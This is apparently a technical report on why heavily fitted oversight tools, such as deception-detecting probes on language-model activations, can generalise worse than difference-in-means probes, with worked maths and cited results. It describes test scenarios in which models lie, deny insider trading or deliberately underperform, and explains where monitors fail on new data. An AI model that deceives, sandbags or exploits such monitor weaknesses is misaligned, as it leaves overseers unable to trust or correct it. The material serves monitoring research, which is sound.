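# Why heavily optimized oversight tools can be sharper yet more brittle than crude ones

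## The tools being compared and the claim about them

People who oversee AI systems rely on tools fitted to data. A company may run a small classifier that flags requests for help with cyberattacks, or score a chatbot's answers with a model trained on human preferences. These tools are then used on cases unlike the examples they learned from. A recurring claim is that the tools optimized most heavily on their examples lose the most accuracy on such cases, so much that a cruder tool ends up more accurate.

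Yoo and Skapars (2026), for example, trained a lie detector in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They used the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's openly available language model, as it processed role-play dialogues that offered an opportunity to lie. The training set held 172 deceptive answers and 59 honest ones. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reproduce one of the scenarios in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. In it, a student must explain a neglected assignment to a teacher, and the deceptive answer invents a grandmother's urgent surgery.

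Yoo and Skapars then applied the detector to other kinds of conversation. In two of the new sets, the model plays a trader who has used inside information, and in another it is told to underperform deliberately at certain tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the detector scored 0.874 when the trader had to confirm an earlier denial, 0.706 when the trader had to write a report, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Detectors trained on the new conversations scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the model's internal activity did contain the information. The researchers also asked a language model to describe the patterns with the most weight in a role-play detector. It described several as surface features, such as an explicit "No" as opposed to an admission.

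Yoo and Skapars used one fitting method throughout, so their experiment doesn't show whether a cruder detector would have worked better on the traders. Answering that question requires defining some terms.

### Tools, data and scores

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. These lists are the model's activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, a larger relative of the model above, each list has 8,192 entries.

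A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for some property, such as deception. A *steering direction* is a vector that an operator adds to or removes from the activations to change what the model does. The same vector can serve both purposes. For instance, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) use one kind of direction in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* both to measure whether a prompt is harmful and to push a model toward refusing or complying. A *safety classifier* uses text or activations to flag dangerous requests or outputs. A *reward model* learns from human preferences to score answers, and developers then train another model to earn high scores from it. This report uses "oversight tool" to mean any of these four.

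Test data are *in-distribution* when they come from the same source as the training data. Researchers usually get them by holding back some examples. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, train on 80% and test on the remaining 20%. *Out-of-distribution* data come from a different source, such as a new topic, a new format or a new kind of lie. Scores on the two can differ greatly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) measured scores above 0.95 within every domain they tested, but probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

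Each of these scores is an AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two deceptive answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible deceptive-honest pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. A value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks honest answers above deceptive ones more often than not.

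AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to all of them would not change it. This makes it convenient for comparing tools whose scores have different units. It is a less complete guide to how a monitor will perform in use, because an operator who can tolerate few false alarms depends on the highest scores. One of Bajwa and Poesio's probes detects high-stakes situations, or those with serious real-world consequences. Its AUROC fell from 0.993 in-distribution to 0.774 on real conversations. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes cases, the share of high-stakes cases it caught fell from 86% to 5%.

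### Two recipes for a direction

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation x by the matching entry of a direction w and adds up the results to get the score w·x. The two methods in dispute differ in how they choose w.

The crude recipe is the *difference in means*:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. If deceptive answers average (3, 2) and honest ones average (1, 2), then θ = (2, 0), and the second entry doesn't affect the score, however much it varies. Once the researcher has chosen the data and the layer, there is nothing left to tune.

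In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) call this a mass-mean probe and also define a version with a *covariance correction*, which replaces θ with Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. The correction discounts noisy directions and turns the probe into linear discriminant analysis, a classifier from the 1930s. Marks and Tegmark already treated the correction as suited to familiar data, applying it only when the test data came from the training dataset and using the plain difference everywhere else.

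The fitted recipe is *logistic regression*. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, it looks for the w and b that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term measures prediction error. Most of it comes from examples on the wrong side of the boundary or only just on the right side, so these examples influence w the most, whereas an average counts every example in a class equally. The second term is the *regularization* penalty. A larger λ keeps the weights small and limits how closely w follows the training data. As λ grows, the fitted direction approaches the difference in means, under conditions given in the theory for limited data.

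*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction trained on every activation can separate two classes better when their averages are a poor guide to the boundary. Marks and Tegmark describe a drawback of this training. If the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for an unrelated feature, logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from truth to cancel the interference. The tilt helps as long as the unrelated feature keeps varying as it did in training.

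### What "heavily optimized" can mean

Both recipes produce a single direction with the same number of entries. Logistic regression is more optimized only because it fits the training labels more closely. Lowering λ or training for longer tightens the fit further, though this is not necessarily harmful. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 passes over their training data and saw at most mild overfitting on separate validation data.

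Some tools are more flexible. The Gemini probes detect when someone asks Google's language model for help with a cyberattack. The simplest one averages w·x over all the tokens in a prompt. An attention probe also learns how much weight to give each token, and other designs first pass the activations through a small neural network. These more complex probes can represent patterns that no single direction can.

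Kramár and colleagues also used selection. They trained each design from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest validation loss, and ran an automated search over designs. Picking the best starting point lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, while moving from the plain linear probe to the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. All their test sets differed from the training data, so in this case flexibility and selection both helped on new data.

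Much depends on the criterion used to select a tool. Ying and colleagues compared difference in means, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis by how well the probes transferred from one domain to another, and chose logistic regression with a very light penalty. Logistic regression had some advantage because they had also used it to shortlist the layers. Still, this kind of search at least favors tools that transfer, while a search on in-distribution scores does not.

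All of this happens while someone is building the tool. Developers may later train another model to score well on it, as they do with reward models. This puts the tool under a different pressure, because it stays fixed while the trained model's outputs move toward whatever earns a high score. Even a difference in means can come under this pressure, while a heavily fitted probe used only for monitoring may never be subject to it. Evidence about one kind of optimization is therefore not enough to draw conclusions about the others.

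### Shared drops, larger drops and reversals

The suspicion predates language models. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that the coarse features of a dataset tend to persist as the world changes, while the fine features that elaborate classifiers exploit do not. Hand fitted a simple linear rule and a more complex decision tree to 2,500 borrowers from a British bank, then applied both to a long run of customers. The tree began with the lower misclassification cost, and its lead started to fade at around the 40,000th customer, but it did not clearly fall behind. The results of Marks and Tegmark, whose paper did much to make difference in means a standard probe, also fall short of the claim. This crude probe transferred about as well as logistic regression on the two larger Llama 2 models they tested, and worse on the smallest.

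The word "brittleness" covers several outcomes that have different practical consequences. The AUROCs in this table are invented, and in each row the fitted tool starts 0.08 ahead.

| Outcome | Crude, in-distribution | Crude, out-of-distribution | Fitted, in-distribution | Fitted, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared drop | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Larger drop for the fitted tool | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
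| Rank reversal | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

In the shared drop, both tools lose 0.15, so the fitted tool keeps its whole lead. In the middle row, the fitted tool loses 0.13 and the crude one 0.08. The fitted tool is more brittle here but still the better one to use. Someone facing new data should prefer the crude tool only in the rank reversal, which happens when the fitted tool's extra loss exceeds its original lead. A study cannot show a reversal if it reports only the size of the drops or only a fitted tool's failure.

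Bajwa and Poesio's probes show all three outcomes, at least roughly. For high-stakes situations, with scores averaged over all tokens, difference in means fell from 0.962 to 0.737 and logistic regression from 0.993 to 0.774, a nearly equal loss. When the same recipes used only the last token, logistic regression fell much further, from 0.968 to 0.686, and finished level with difference in means, which fell from 0.885 to 0.687. For deception probes on the last token, the ranking reversed, with logistic regression ahead by 0.996 to 0.948 in-distribution but behind by 0.818 to 0.959 on a new set of dialogues. That set has only 54 examples, and the error ranges overlap. Averaging over all tokens shrank the gap on it to 0.974 against 0.992, so the outcome depended on which tokens were scored, which has little to do with how heavily the direction was optimized.

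Reversals can also be limited to certain kinds of data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), difference in means beat logistic regression by an average of 0.070 on clinical notes, whose shorthand is furthest from the textbook prose of the training data. The two methods performed similarly on the other styles of writing. *Latent Undertow* (2026) compares probe designs on 29 datasets, each time training on 28 and testing on the one left out. More flexible designs do better on average, but on one dataset a linear probe catches the largest share of positive cases and a flexible design catches the smallest. Any test of the claim therefore has to specify which new data it covers.

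Several kinds of evidence bear on this claim. Mathematical theory can identify which conditions produce a reversal, provided its assumptions hold. Transfer tests on unseen datasets show how often reversals occur in practice, but they change many things at once. Controlled experiments isolate a cause. For example, Karlekar and colleagues train probes on data where the context predicts the label, then weaken, remove or reverse that link. Intervention tests show whether a direction affects what a model does. Training a system against a reward model shows what happens when the system adapts to the tool, and deployed monitors show which differences remain under real traffic and limits on false alarms.

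## Theory: what fitting harder does when data are limited

Difference in means is a limiting case of logistic regression. With a very strong penalty, or after only one training step, logistic regression gives the difference in means. Weakening the penalty or training for longer turns the direction away from it, toward a known limit. The practical question is how much this extra fitting helps or hurts when only a few hundred labelled examples are available.

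### From averages to the closest examples

Let L be the quantity that logistic regression minimizes, the average prediction error plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². Training follows the gradient of L downhill. Differentiating with respect to w gives

∇L = −(1/n) Σᵢ pᵢyᵢxᵢ + λw, where pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)))

Here pᵢ is the probability that the current probe assigns to the wrong label for example i, and it sets how strongly that example pulls on w. Training usually starts from w = 0 and b = 0, where every pᵢ equals 1/2 and the penalty term vanishes:

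∇L = −(1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

If half the examples are positive and half negative, the positive ones add up to (n/2)μ₊ and the negative ones to (n/2)μ₋, so

∇L = −(1/2n) × (n/2)(μ₊ − μ₋) = −θ/4

A first step of size η therefore gives w = (η/4)θ, which is the difference in means multiplied by a constant that doesn't affect how examples are ranked. If the classes differ in size, like the 172 deceptive and 59 honest answers of Yoo and Skapars, the first step still points along θ as long as the researcher subtracts the overall average from every activation beforehand.

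A strong penalty has the same effect. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so λw = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢyᵢxᵢ. The length of the right-hand side can't exceed the average length of the activations, so w shrinks toward zero as λ grows. The scores w·xᵢ then become negligible, each pᵢ returns to 1/2 if the classes are balanced, and w approaches θ/(4λ).

A small example shows how the direction of w changes after the first step. The two positive examples are at (1, 2) and (7, 0), and the two negative ones are at (−1, −2) and (−7, 0). The class averages are (4, 1) and (−4, −1), so θ = (8, 2), and a first step of size 0.2 gives w = (0.4, 0.1). The positive examples now score 0.6 and 2.8, and their pᵢ have fallen from 0.5 to 0.35 and 0.06. The example at (1, 2) now has about six times the weight of the one at (7, 0), so the next steps turn w toward it. With no penalty, the direction of w eventually approaches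 that of (1, 2), about 49 degrees from its direction after the first step.

That limit is the *maximum-margin* direction, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the closest examples. In the example, turning from (4, 1) to (1, 2) increases the distance between the boundary and the nearest example from 1.46 to 2.24. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent on the unpenalized logistic loss converges to this direction on any dataset that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. Once w is long, pᵢ falls almost exponentially with an example's score, so only the examples nearest the boundary still have influence. Shrinking λ to zero leads to the same limit, according to an earlier result that the paper cites.

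The convergence is very slow. After t steps, the training loss falls as 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and its limit usually shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes w in late training as mostly growing longer while its direction slowly rotates. A researcher who trains an unpenalized probe for a fixed number of steps may therefore stop well short of maximum margin. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam, a common choice for training neural networks, can lead to a different limit.

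Perfect separation is common with language-model activations because they have so many dimensions. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2020) shows that when two classes are Gaussian clouds around opposite centers, a linear boundary will very probably separate the training examples if the number of dimensions exceeds the number of examples by more than two. The lie-detection dataset has only 231 answers, so it easily meets this condition. Even meaningless labels are usually separable when there are fewer than two examples per dimension, or fewer than 8,192 examples here. Perfect training accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything real.

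With many more examples than dimensions, and classes that overlap, the endpoint changes. Suppose that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ. The log of the ratio of their densities at x is

−½(x − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₊) + ½(x − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₋) = (Σ⁻¹θ)·x + constant

The terms quadratic in x cancel because both classes have the same Σ. Logistic regression assumes log-odds of this linear form, so with enough data it recovers w = Σ⁻¹θ, the covariance-corrected direction.

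The direction a probe learns also depends on what the penalty applies to. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analyze penalties on the scores w·xᵢ instead of the weights. One example is label smoothing, which trains a classifier toward slightly less than full confidence. Such a penalty gives each example a finite target score, and the fit then clusters the scores within each class as tightly as it can relative to their average. For Gaussian data, Beck and colleagues prove that the best direction under this criterion is Σ⁻¹θ. In their simulations, the direction jumped as soon as the penalty was above zero and then hardly changed as they increased it. More regularization can thus move a probe toward the difference in means or toward its covariance-corrected version, and the second requires information about Σ.

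### What a few hundred examples can estimate

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries (4,096 × 4,097 / 2). Suppose a researcher has 400 labelled examples, 200 in each class. After subtracting the class averages, these examples vary in at most 398 independent directions. The estimated variance in the remaining 3,698 directions is zero, although the true variance is not. The estimated matrix is therefore singular, so the Σ⁻¹ in the formula doesn't exist. A common substitute, the pseudo-inverse, inverts the matrix only in the directions with nonzero estimated variance and ignores the rest, which here is 90% of the space.

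The averages are much easier to estimate. If an entry has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the difference between two averages of 200 examples each has a standard error of 0.1, but these small errors add up over thousands of entries. Suppose the noise is equal and independent in all 4,096 entries and the true class averages are 4 standard deviations apart. The true direction would have an AUROC of 0.998. The squared errors in the estimated θ sum to about 41, compared with a squared signal of 16, and the AUROC of the estimated direction falls to about 0.93. This is a substantial loss, but the probe still works well on data too limited to define the corrected version.

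Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, proved a theorem about this contrast. They compared the full covariance correction with an "independence rule" that divides each entry of θ by that entry's variance and ignores all correlations. This rule slightly refines the difference in means, and the two coincide when every entry has the same variance. They assume two equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix. They also assume that the variance in every direction stays between fixed bounds, the classes remain a minimum distance apart, and the class centers lie in a restricted set where later coordinates matter less and less.

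Under these assumptions, if p/n grows without limit, the worst-case error of the full correction (with the pseudo-inverse) tends to 1/2, the same as guessing. The independence rule's worst-case error stays below 1/2 as long as (log p)/n tends to zero. Its size depends on K, the largest possible ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If the best possible classifier had a 5% error rate, the independence rule's worst-case error would be 5% at K = 1, 11% at K = 5 and 17% at K = 10. Actual errors should usually be lower. On a leukaemia dataset where Bickel and Levina put K at roughly 30, the independence rule did much better than the full correction.

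The bound on K is the most worrying assumption. Bickel and Levina give a simple example where it fails, in which every pair of features has the same correlation ρ. The largest eigenvalue is then 1 + (p − 1)ρ and all the others are 1 − ρ. With 4,096 features and a correlation of only 0.1, K is about 456, and as p grows, the independence rule's worst-case accuracy also falls to chance. A single source of variation shared by all the entries of an activation, such as the length or format of a text, could have this effect. Ignoring correlations is therefore likely to work well when they are moderate, but not when a strong shared nuisance overlaps with θ.

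The crude tool needs far less data than the corrected one, but it still needs a minimum amount. Fan and Fan, following up on Bickel and Levina's theorem, showed that even the independence rule can do no better than guessing if it uses every feature, because the errors in the estimated class centers accumulate. Similarly, in the calculation above, if p grew while the signal and the number of examples stayed fixed, the squared error would keep rising and the estimated θ would become mostly noise.

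In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared how many examples logistic regression and naive Bayes need. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class. With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate, because it converges to the best linear classifier. It needs a number of examples roughly proportional to p, the number of features, to get close to that optimum. Naive Bayes can approach its own, possibly worse, optimum with a number proportional to log p. It estimates each parameter separately, and the chance that any one estimate is far off falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a modest increase in data is enough to handle a large increase in p.

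For the logarithmic rate, Ng and Jordan also assume that the features have a bounded range and variances that don't approach zero, and that the total score is reliably far from the decision threshold. The last condition holds, for example, if a fixed share of the features are informative and the features really are independent within each class. If only a handful of the 4,096 entries carry information about deception, the guarantee may not apply. Their experiments on 15 standard datasets mostly followed the predicted pattern, with naive Bayes ahead on small training sets and logistic regression catching up or overtaking it on larger ones.

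Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments and were less convinced. They saw the two regimes on all eight datasets with continuous features but on only three of the seven with discrete ones. In simulations, the rules based on Gaussian classes stayed ahead at every sample size when the data matched their assumptions. When the data violated those assumptions badly, logistic regression generally won, and the simpler methods showed no clear advantage at small sample sizes. These simulations show that a crossover isn't guaranteed, but they used only two features, so they are weak evidence about problems with thousands of dimensions, where the difference between p and log p matters. On the real continuous datasets, Xue and Titterington also found that ignoring correlations worked better than estimating them when examples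 were scarce and worse when they were plentiful, as the theory suggests.

Decades earlier, psychologists had found that an even cruder method was competitive. Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reviewed studies that predicted outcomes from a few measurements of each person. One method fitted the weights by regression. Another put the measurements on a common scale and added them up, with the signs chosen in advance. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

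| Outcome | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated | Best linear fit to the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Regression clearly beat equal weights on the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 people for each predictor. On the two smaller samples, its correlation dropped by 0.12 and 0.16 under cross-validation, and equal weights did better. Dawes reports that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 observations per predictor before its weights beat equal ones on new cases. Applied literally to 4,096 activation entries, that ratio would require at least 61,000 examples. The rule concerns unpenalized regression, so it greatly overstates what a regularized probe needs, but it does show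 that a typical probe dataset is far too small for unpenalized fitting to be safe.

Equal weights do well partly because predictions are insensitive to moderate errors in the weights. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are swapped. This tolerance depends on having the right signs. In Dawes's examples, people supplied the signs from what they already knew, such as that good grades predict success in graduate school. Nobody knows in advance whether a particular entry of an activation should rise or fall when a model lies. A difference in means has to estimate the signs from the same limited data, so it has less of an advantage than Dawes's equal weights.

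### Ridge-penalized probes

A researcher can also choose a point between the two ends of the path. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose logistic regression with a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared weights). They choose its strength separately for each model, layer and concept by accuracy on validation data. They also analyze such probes mathematically, in a setting where n and p both grow large at a fixed ratio, the features are independent Gaussians, and a hidden "true" direction determines the label probabilities.

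In this model the fitted direction is the sum of a part along the true direction, with size α, and estimation noise at right angles to it, with size σ. The cosine similarity between the probe and the true direction is α/√(α² + σ²), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Two probes trained on separate samples have a similarity of about α²/(α² + σ²), because they share the signal but not the noise. If their similarity is 0.81, each has a similarity of about 0.9 with the true direction. The penalty changes both α and σ, and test accuracy does not simply rise or fall as λ grows, so an intermediate value can be best.

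According to this theory, accuracy should depend more on n/p than on n alone. Gao and colleagues tested this by training on subsets of different sizes in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. A predictor based on the theory tracked the changes in accuracy well, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. That figure uses the best-matching penalty for each combination, so it somewhat overstates how well the theory fits. Still, real activations seem to follow the theory's main trend, even though they are neither Gaussian nor independent.

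Their main experiment covers six language models and six datasets, on topics such as sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech. The test examples always come from the same dataset as the training examples. At the layer with the best validation accuracy, the tuned probe averaged 86.6%. Logistic regression with a light, fixed penalty averaged 83.6%, and difference in means 82.7%.

Difference in means beat the lightly penalized probe in 14 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, including all six models on a dataset called Common, where it won by up to 4.1 percentage points. It beat the tuned probe only twice, by 0.1 and 0.2 points, both times on a dataset about cities where nearly every method scored around 99%. Much of logistic regression's apparent weakness on these datasets therefore came from a poor choice of penalty.

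The comparison is imperfect because the tuned probe rescales every activation entry to the same variance before fitting, and the difference in means does not. In the original units, a very strong penalty therefore leads to something close to Bickel and Levina's independence rule instead of the plain θ. Accuracy also depends on a threshold, which for difference in means was the midpoint between the class averages. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the gap might have been smaller by that measure.

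Gao and colleagues also measured how much each direction changed when they repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the examples. The typical similarity between runs, averaged over layers, was 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the fixed one. Difference in means was steadier on average than either, which confirms that averaging suppresses estimation noise. But every run drew on the same dataset, so a direction could be perfectly stable in this test without being robust in general, if it depended on a quirk of that dataset.

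### From estimation error to rank reversal

Estimation error can explain why a crude tool beats a fitted one, but it doesn't by itself explain a rank reversal. Random errors in w add noise to the score of every example the probe hasn't seen, including new examples from the training source. If those errors are large enough to make logistic regression worse than difference in means, it should already score lower on an ordinary held-out test, as it did on Common. The crude tool is then better on familiar data too, so the ranking hasn't reversed. Ng and Jordan's crossover isn't this kind of reversal either, because it occurs as the training set grows, with test data from the same source throughout.

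In the simplest mathematical settings, the crude tool is the best choice in-distribution. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) recounts a result for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same noise in every direction: for two standard loss functions, the best ridge penalty is infinitely strong at every sample size. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) shows that averaging is as good as any possible method in the limit of large n and p, for balanced classes whose centers are equally long and at right angles to one another. However, Wang and Thrampoulidis identify conditions in which a probe with no penalty beats penalized ones even though it fits the training data perfectly. Whether close fitting hurts therefore depends on how the noise is distributed across directions.

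Tuning the penalty changes this. The usual procedure is to train probes with several values of λ and keep the one that does best on validation data from the training source. If the values include very large ones, one of the probes will be nearly identical to the difference in means, possibly rescaled. The chosen probe will then do at least about as well in-distribution as the crude one, apart from chance variation in the validation set. The procedure gives no similar assurance for a new source. The invented AUROCs below show what can happen.

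| Penalty | Same source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong (difference in means) | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Moderate | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Light | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| None (maximum margin) | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Comparing the first and last rows shows the crude tool ahead on both sources. Tuning the penalty on same-source data selects the moderate one and produces a rank reversal: the fitted probe scores 0.94 against the crude tool's 0.90 on familiar data, but 0.80 against 0.82 on new data. Tuning still helped on the new source, where it raised the fitted probe's score from 0.70 to 0.80. The ranking reversed because tuning fully corrected the probe's weakness on familiar data but only partly corrected its weakness on new data. The remaining gap comes from patterns that help within the training source but fail outside it, and no amount of same-source validation can expose them. The obvious alternative is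 to validate on sources left out of training.

The choice of λ can also be close to arbitrary, because on easy datasets many penalties give nearly perfect validation accuracy. Small validation sets make the choice even less reliable. With 40 validation examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is almost 5 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the tuned and untuned probes in Gao and colleagues' averages. In the four-point example above, the directions (4, 1) and (1, 2) both classify everything correctly, so accuracy on similar data would not distinguish them. But if the second entry were meaningless on a new source, (1, 2) would lose far more accuracy.

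This suggests a test for which problem a given probe has. If the cause is estimation error, the fitted probe should also do badly on held-out data from the training source, and more examples from that source should close the gap. If the fitted probe still beats the crude one on data from the training source but does worse on new data, however many examples it gets, the cause must be a difference between the two sources, such as a change in a nuisance feature.

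## Theory: which kinds of change favor which tool

If an activation moves by Δ, a probe's score moves by w·Δ. *GRIT* (2025) uses this fact to bound the harm from a change in the data in terms of how far the unstable features move and how much weight the tool gives them. Fitting affects only the weight. Two small examples with exact answers show that heavier fitting can put either more or less weight on the features that will change.

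### Tilting away from a nuisance

The tilt that Marks and Tegmark describe arises when the directions for truth and an unrelated feature are not at right angles. A change in the unrelated feature then changes the score of a probe that points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the unrelated feature, but the difference in means does not, because the feature averages out of it.

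Suppose that each activation has two entries:

x = y(1, 0) + z(0.6, 0.8) + ε

Here y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, z is a nuisance with average 0 and variance 1, and ε is independent noise with variance 0.25 in each entry. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0). The covariance within each class is

Σ = [0.61, 0.48; 0.48, 0.89]

where 0.61 is 0.6² + 0.25, 0.48 is 0.6 × 0.8, and 0.89 is 0.8² + 0.25. The determinant is 0.61 × 0.89 − 0.48² = 0.3125, which gives

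Σ⁻¹θ = (2/0.3125) × (0.89, −0.48)

Only the direction matters, so this simplifies to about (1, −0.54), which is 28 degrees from truth. Logistic regression reaches the same direction on Gaussian data given enough examples, so the corrected direction can stand in for a heavily fitted probe.

Both directions, (1, 0) and (1, −0.54), give true statements an average score of 1 and false ones −1. With a threshold at zero, the accuracy is Φ(1/s), where s is the standard deviation of the scores within a class and Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. For a direction w, s² is the nuisance's variance times (w·(0.6, 0.8))², plus 0.25‖w‖² from the noise. For the difference in means, s² is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, and the accuracy is Φ(1.28) = 90.0%. For the corrected direction, the nuisance contributes (0.6 − 0.54 × 0.8)² ≈ 0.03 to s² and the noise contributes 0.32. The accuracy is therefore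 Φ(1.69) = 95.4%.

The tilt removes most of the nuisance but adds a little noise. The table shows what happens when the nuisance changes after training and both probes stay fixed.

| Nuisance in the new data | Means: nuisance + noise variance | Means: accuracy | Corrected: nuisance + noise variance | Corrected: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 + 0.25 | 90.0% | 0.03 + 0.32 | 95.4% |
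| Direction becomes (0.6, −0.8) | 0.36 + 0.25 | 90.0% | 1.06 + 0.32 | 80.2% |
| Variance grows to 4 | 1.44 + 0.25 | 77.9% | 0.11 + 0.32 | 93.5% |

The ranking reverses in the middle row because the tilt that used to cancel the nuisance now adds to it (0.6 − 0.43 becomes 0.6 + 0.43). In the last row, the nuisance is stronger but keeps its direction, so the tilt still cancels it and the fitted probe's lead grows from about 5 points to about 16. More varied prompt formatting might have this effect, while a new domain with a different dominant nuisance would be closer to the middle row.

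The nuisance direction has to turn fairly far before the crude tool, the difference in means, overtakes the corrected probe. In training, the nuisance lies 53 degrees from the truth direction, and the corrected probe stays ahead as long as that angle is between about 4 and 71 degrees. The crude tool also leads slightly when new data are unusually clean, with a nuisance variance below about 0.22. If the nuisance disappears altogether, the crude tool scores 97.7% and the corrected probe 96.1%, because the probe's tilt then only adds noise.

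The same calculation works for AUROC, which equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by s. This formula assumes only that the scores within each class are roughly Gaussian. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found that it closely matched the AUROCs of logistic-regression probes on language-model activations from new datasets. After the nuisance turns, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.965 for the difference in means and 0.885 for the corrected direction, so the reversal doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

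### When the nuisance predicts the label

Unlike z in the tilt example, which was unrelated to truth, a spurious feature is related to the label during training, so it doesn't average out. Suppose the genuine feature is x₁ = y plus noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature is x₂ = 2y plus noise of variance 16. The difference in means is (2, 4), or (1, 2) after rescaling. The correction divides each entry by its variance, which gives (2/1, 4/16), or (1, 0.125) after rescaling.

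The difference in means has weights (1, 2), so positive examples have an average score of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and a variance of 1 + 2² × 16 = 65. Its accuracy is Φ(5/8.06) = 73.2%. The corrected direction has weights (1, 0.125), which give an average and a variance of 1.25 and an accuracy of Φ(1.25/1.12) = 86.8%. If the link between x₂ and the label flips, so that x₂ = −2y plus the same noise, the average scores become 1 − 4 = −3 and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Accuracy then drops to 35.5% for the difference in means, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and to 74.9% for the corrected direction.

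The difference in means weights each entry by the distance between the class averages, regardless of how noisy the entry is, so it gives the spurious feature x₂ twice the weight of x₁. A probe using x₁ alone would score 84.1% both before and after the flip, which is better than the crude probe scores even on the training source.

The corrected probe gains 2.7 points over x₁ alone in training and loses 9.2 after the flip. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off between a model's dependence on a spurious feature and its test loss, which implies that relying on the feature can improve in-distribution performance.

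The correction protected the probe here only because x₂ was noisy. Suppose instead that x₂ = 0.5y plus noise of variance 0.04, which makes it a small but very precise cue. The difference in means is then proportional to (1, 0.5) and the corrected direction to (1, 12.5). When x₂'s relationship to y flips after training, the difference-in-means probe drops from 89.3% to 77.2% accuracy, and the corrected probe drops from 99.6% to 2.6%. So a precise spurious feature is much more dangerous for the corrected probe, while a large, noisy one is much more dangerous for the difference-in-means probe.

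Marks and Tegmark found in their data that the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth can reverse when the statement is negated. The log probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to statements such as "The city of Beijing is in China" had a correlation of 0.85 with truth, but the correlation was −0.63 for the same kind of statement with "not" added. After "The city of Paris is not in," for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false.

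They then trained probes on statements together with their opposites, and average accuracy on other datasets improved. The spurious-feature example shows why this can work. If half of the training data have x₂ = 2y plus noise and half have x₂ = −2y plus noise, the class averages of x₂ are equal and θ becomes (2, 0). Both recipes then give x₂ no weight, and both score 84.1% on either kind of data. In this case, balancing the training data helps more than the choice of recipe.

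### Why maximum-margin fitting favors high-variance features

With only a few hundred examples, a lightly penalized probe is usually closer to the maximum-margin direction, which has its own bias. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) traces this bias to the length of w.

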